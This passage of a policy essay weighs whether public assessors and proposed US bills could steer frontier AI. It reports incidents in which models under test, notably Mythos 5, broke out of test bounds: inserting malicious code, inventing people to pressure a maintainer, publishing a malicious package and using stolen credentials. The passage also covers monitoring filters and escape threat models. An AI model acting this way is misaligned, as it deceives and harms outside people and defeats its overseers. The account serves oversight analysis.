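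Models took 19 actions outside the test, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alarm and found no resulting harm.

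The models had no instructions to deceive anyone, but they also had no rules on how they could use the internet, and some of AISI's instructions wrongly implied that the task had no solution within the permitted network. These mistakes explain part of the behaviour, though Mythos 5 also went beyond the test in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI could not say with certainty when the model had identified the people it was dealing with as real.

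Private testers had similar accidents at about the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI had both hired outside firms to run hacking exercises in which the models were supposed to have no internet access.

| Tester | Internet access | Models | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Deliberate | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs |
| A partner of Anthropic | By mistake | Four Claude models | Models entered other organisations' systems in seven runs |
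| Irregular, a partner of OpenAI | By mistake | OpenAI models | A model broke into a real website whose name matched a fictional target |

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September, after searching about 481 million transcripts. The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to reach a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic first took this at face value and mainly blamed the faulty set-up. When its researchers later replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

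Pre-deployment testing had not revealed any of this in time. Anthropic admitted that its own pre-release checks had given no warning of such serious behaviour. AISI made its discovery after the companies had released both models, and through a security alarm rather than the test itself. The incidents showed how the models behaved with fewer safeguards, but ordinary customers never had access to them in that form.

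### What followed the incidents

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It limited internet access, added monitoring that can block a model during a run, and changed how it designs evaluations. By 1 October it could resume most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Later that month AISI (2026) published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. The repairs were sensible, but they changed AISI's own practice rather than a company's product.

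Anthropic made changes that affect its models more directly. It added pre-release tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and built a filter that blocks a model when it tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. It also set conditions for partners who test unreleased models without the usual safeguards, and hired METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to investigate.

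AISI deserves only part of the credit for this, because Anthropic would very likely have made most of the changes anyway. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July, and its September assessment explicitly left AISI's case for later. AISI's finding probably made the problem harder to dismiss as one partner's faulty set-up, since Mythos 5 had also behaved badly in a different test.

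OpenAI's response has a clearer connection to AISI. In its statement of 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described both AISI's incident and Irregular's, and promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, internet access and monitoring. This promise is closest to level 2 because it was a plan to change procedures, and AISI's incident was one of its two direct causes.

Newer Claude models behaved better in Anthropic's replay of the exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, against roughly 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The incidents probably explain little of that difference. Mythos 5.1 was out by 9 September, about six weeks after the incidents were first disclosed, and most of the work of training it was probably already done when that happened. Anthropic suspects that earlier changes to its training helped.

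British testers may also have lost access. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had, for the first time, released a model, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to AISI. Later in September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. This would be Anthropic's second refusal within a month. The timing suggests a connection with the July incident but does not prove one.

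AISI can still study a model after its release, but by then it cannot influence the launch. On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. That finding stays at level 1 unless OpenAI changed the model or its safeguards in response. It also raises doubts about how much the companies had learned from the summer.

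### Safer releases or different capabilities?

All the documented effects concern how safely a company released a model, who could use it or how it was tested. To steer frontier AI in a fuller sense, an assessment would have to change which abilities companies try to build. A company might, for example, leave an ability out of its next model because testers had found it too dangerous. None of the five bodies has a documented effect of this kind.

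Anthropic's changes to its training come nearest to steering the technology. The company says it has renewed its efforts to remove training exercises that reward bad behaviour, and is adding more that teach a model to respect limits. If that works, future models will be less reckless when they attack a test network, but just as capable of attacking one. Government testers were also only a minor cause of the change.

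AISI has studied filtering dangerous material out of the data from which a model first learns, so that the model never acquires certain knowledge. In October 2026 it found that this worked well for models that design proteins, although further training could undo the effect. The method is still a research result, but if a developer adopted it because of AISI, that would be much better evidence of steering than another repaired safeguard, because the developer would be building a different model.

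AISI also influences research by paying for it. In February 2026 its Alignment Project announced grants for 60 projects on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and new partners brought the total funding to £27 million. The money very probably paid for work that would otherwise have happened later or not at all. This funding reaches level 3 for safety research, but through grants rather than an assessment, and it has not been shown to change what the companies build.

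Companies have meanwhile kept improving their models' ability to hack, which testers watched most closely. AISI found in 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased. Companies have not held back, partly because the same skill has legitimate uses. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair it, so when testers show that a model is good at finding flaws, they also give customers a reason to buy it.

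## Whether a comparable body could steer frontier AI

On 29 October 2026 four Democrats and one Republican, led by Mark Takano, introduced H.R. 10946 in the House of Representatives, which would revive OTA as a Congressional Office of Technology. The sponsors want independent experts to advise Congress on subjects such as AI, fusion energy and biotechnology (Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026).

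The office would start with fewer advantages on frontier AI than OTA had on energy research or hazardous waste. But governments have considerable power over AI companies, and some of the companies' leaders now say they want limits.

### Private money, fast releases and hidden models

In every earlier case, public money paid for the technology or a law governed its use. Private investors pay for most of frontier AI, so Congress can't stop a model the way it stopped the supersonic airliner, by refusing to fund it. An assessment office would also have far fewer resources than the AI companies. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. The latest funding request for a revived OTA was $6 million, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office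 is underway* (Will, 2026).

An assessment office may still be able to influence a privately funded technology. Congress banned most of the lie detector tests that employers ran at their own expense. But the unions wanted that ban, and polygraph examiners were a small trade. AI companies have far more money for lobbying than the examiners had, and many businesses now rely on AI products.

Speed is a more serious obstacle. OTA's studies took 18 months on average. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 by June 2026 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, by early September, so an 18-month study would span about six such intervals. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. A slow study would be a poor guide to what the newest model can do,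 but it could still help with questions that change slowly, such as who should pay when a model causes harm.

An assessor also needs access to the companies' models, including those stronger than the ones they sell. In October 2026 the independent evaluator METR had deep access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

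When an agency withheld data, OTA could usually ask its board members for help. An evaluator that works with a company's permission has no one comparable to ask.

Competition discourages restraint, because a company that holds back alone may lose customers to its rivals and governments worry about falling behind other countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues against a pause on the grounds that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Any national assessor would face this argument whenever it wanted to delay an important model.

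### What governments can already control

The US government can already limit who uses a new model, as it did in June 2026. An assessor would need some way to influence how officials use that power.

| Government power | How an assessment could affect its use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Agencies buy only models that have passed a test | Companies have many other customers |
| Chip exports | Findings about dangerous abilities help decide who may buy advanced chips | Restrains foreign developers more than American ones |
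| Liability | A written warning makes it harder for a company to plead ignorance after an accident | Works mainly after the harm |
| Market access | Companies may sell only models that have passed a test | Does not cover use inside the company |

Government procurement looks most like NICE's power, but an AI company that loses government contracts can keep selling to everyone else, while a drug company has no other customer in England as large as the health service. Control over market access would give an assessor more influence, and the EU already has a version of it.

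Company leaders have also made it easier for politicians to discuss restraint. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, according to Karpf. About two weeks later, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what they called super intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but is voluntary.

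### How to measure a limit

To agree on limits, companies need a common measure of how capable a model is. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman took up the idea of limits on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

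Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which is about 2.1 for the first model and 1.4 for the second. Lower is better on both scales.

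Under Pachocki's plan, each company would promise not to cross a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Four days after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's loss figures and an analysis of the plan. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it.

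Companies train a model in two main stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict text, and loss measures its prediction error. During reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems and is rewarded for doing well. Pretraining loss does not measure what the model gains in this second stage. Suppose two companies both stop pretraining at a perplexity of 4, but one then spends ten times as much as the other on reinforcement learning. Its model may be much better at breaking into computer networks, yet a limit on pretraining loss would treat both models alike. Kaplan also argued that companies could easily game the measure, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

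The first objection seems decisive against using perplexity alone, though Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements. Limits may still be possible. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures are more closely related to the danger both companies worry about, AI improving itself without human control. But outsiders can't work them out from a finished product, so somebody has to check them inside the company.

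A public assessor could do that checking and also choose the measure. Under Pachocki's plan, each company would be responsible for keeping its own promise, and each has an interest in a measure that leaves it more room than its rivals. But a public limit would bring political pressure. British ministers took control of NICE's cost limit within months of a trade deal, and a limit on when a company could train its next model would be worth far more to the people lobbying over it.

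### What the bills would create

H.R. 10946 would not give the new office any such role. According to Will, the office would report on important trends in science and technology and would have to answer questions from Congress within two weeks. It would coordinate with the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service to avoid repeating their work. Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, industry or research groups, serving for up to a year.

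The two-week deadline addresses the old complaint that OTA was too slow. In that time, a well-informed adviser can explain a published safety test or point out that a clause in a bill would miss most of the models it was meant to cover. Two weeks is too short for a new study, let alone for testing a model that the office has never seen. The new office would also more closely resemble the Congressional Research Service, and OTA's critics asked in 1995 why Congress needed both OTA and the Service.

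Money is a bigger problem. The bill names no sum, and a budget of $6 million would be about a quarter of what OTA cost in 1995, before adjusting for inflation. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, that budget would pay for 24 people to cover all of science and technology. Short secondments would bring in people who know current models, but they would leave at about the time members of Congress had learned which of them to contact. Someone on leave from an AI company would also be advising on rules for the company they would return to.

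The campaign's best argument is that members of Congress should not have to rely on a seller's own short summary, which *I Want My OTA* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) calls "the sparknotes from a salesman". *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) and *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (Tudor, 2026) also call for Congress to rebuild its own expertise. A small office could well improve the wording of an AI law, as OTA probably did with the polygraph ban. That would be level 2, and any effect on the models would depend on the law.

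Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of H.R. 10946, also introduced the main frontier AI bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers.

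Anthropic meanwhile circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. It would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only a federal judge could order the block, at the Commerce Department's request, and other agencies would have no power to suspend a model, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

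| | H.R. 10946 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Staff of a congressional office | Independent evaluators who must meet set requirements | Independent evaluators who register and can certify themselves |
| Main task | Advise Congress | Audit developers and their models | Audit developers and their models |
| Stopping a model | No role | Easier than under Anthropic's draft | Only through a federal court |
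| State laws on frontier AI | Not its subject | Overrides many | Overrides many, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risks |
| Status | Introduced 29 October 2026 | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Not introduced; Anthropic promised changes |

The comparison of the last two columns comes mostly from Hashim's strongly critical article, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). Hashim also credits Anthropic's draft with better rules on company security and on AI that automates AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented proposals the company had made since June. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise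 it. Amodei's November essay then outlined broader legislation, including evaluators inside companies and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

The FRONTIER Act has made little visible progress. In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pushing for a committee to take it up in September and wanted to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). On 16 September, members of both parties urged House leaders to act on AI immediately. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported the next day that none of those bills had reached the House floor. H.R. 10946 had only about two months left when its sponsors introduced it, and similar bills failed in earlier Congresses. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027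 will have to start again.

A narrower bill would put CAISI, the American testing centre, into law. The House science committee approved it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Passing it would protect a body that already tests models, which may matter more for frontier AI than creating a new office to cover all technology.

Passing a law would still leave much of the work undone. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about a separate OpenAI proposal for regulation, in which the listed duties have to be carried out in sequence and have prerequisites that the proposal doesn't state. Before a government can compare companies' safety tests, for example, someone has to decide what those tests should measure.

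### One dangerous model under three systems

Suppose an assessor tests an unreleased model and concludes that it could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The company disagrees and plans to release the model in two weeks. What happens next depends on what the assessor has the power to do.

Two of the periods in the table come from real proposals. Anthropic's draft would give evaluators 72 hours to alert the Commerce Department, and H.R. 10946 allows two weeks for an answer. The other periods are guesses: ten days for Commerce to prepare its case, two weeks for the judge, 13 days for the company to make a repair, and two weeks for the assessor to test it.

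| Date | The assessor can only report | The government must go to court | Release needs the assessor's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The assessor warns the company | The assessor warns the company | The assessor refuses approval |
| 4 March | A committee hears of the danger and questions its technology office | The assessor alerts Commerce | The company works on a repair |
| 14 March | The office is preparing its answer | Commerce petitions the court | The company submits the repaired model |
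| 15 March | The company can release the model | The company can release the model unless a judge has already stopped it | The model stays unreleased |
| 18 March | The office answers the committee | The judge considers the evidence | The assessor tests the repair |
| 28 March | Congress has no law ready | The judge rules | The assessor approves the model or refuses again |

An assessor that can only report its findings depends on the company's cooperation. Companies often cooperate, and have fixed some faults within a day of hearing about them. The assessor could also make its findings public, unless its contract forbids this. But in this case the company does not accept the finding, and Congress gets its answer three days after the release.

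The government might stop the model by going to court, though probably not by 15 March. Commerce would have to make a detailed case separate from the assessor's. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to either and would have to consider the harm that a ban would do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not also tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The company could also argue that a danger is not imminent if it depends on a criminal who may never appear.

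A late ruling might still help. The draft covers the use of a model as well as its release, so the judge can order the company to switch off a model that runs only on the company's computers. If the company has published the model for anyone to download, by 28 March other people will have copies that the company cannot switch off.

Requiring approval before release keeps a model unreleased while people argue about it, but it also makes every harmless model wait. With 40 models a year, two of them seriously dangerous, and a test that is right 90 percent of the time about both kinds, an assessor would refuse an average of 1.8 dangerous models and 3.8 harmless ones each year. About two thirds of its refusals would be mistakes, and it would still approve a dangerous model about once every five years. Retesting would clear some of the wrongly refused models but take more time.

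Under all three systems, the company can use the model internally throughout March, whatever happens to the release. If the danger is that the model escapes or helps build a more dangerous successor, a decision at release comes too late. The assessor would need a say before the company trains a model or uses it for its own research. Amodei's proposed speed limit is aimed at this stage, and a public body that could enforce such a limit would come much closer to steering the technology than a body that only approved products for sale.

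### Capture, delay and political misuse

The more power an assessor has, the more companies gain by influencing it. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but a company could still hire a more lenient evaluator the following year. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Standards for evaluators would reduce the problem, and public funding would mean companies no longer paid their evaluators directly. Neither would stop an assessor from gradually identifying with the work it oversees, as OPECST did with the French waste programme.

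Amodei has more faith in competition between companies. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which recruits choose the company with better safety practices and its rivals then copy those practices. This may well happen with practices that cost little, but the argument is less convincing for a long delay to a profitable model. Karpf argues that the industry should not police itself when commercial pressure is a large part of the danger.

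Delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure many others. He still wants companies to slow down, but his example is a reason to hold back only models with serious and specific dangers. Outdated rules could cause needless delay and miss real risks. Lawfare warned that definitions of AI in current bills may not fit future models, and Hashim criticised Anthropic's draft for never letting Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

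Political misuse is the best argument for involving a court. A president who could block models freely could punish a company that had annoyed him or favour one that had supported him. Hashim attributes the draft's restrictions to Anthropic's experience with a "capricious executive branch", and the June export order makes fear of such misuse reasonable. The draft would make a dangerous model hard to stop, as its critics say, but a weaker court would make it easier for a president to misuse the power to block models.

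A temporary hold could resolve part of this conflict. If the assessor's finding on 1 March froze the release for 30 days, and only a court could extend the freeze, the model would stay off the market on 15 March and the judge would still rule in time. The president could not keep a model off the market for long without good evidence. The assessor would need protection from the White House, perhaps through a director with a fixed term and a board split evenly between the parties, as OTA had. Even then, a hostile assessor could do a lot of damage with repeated 30-day holds in an industry where a company may release a new model every three months.
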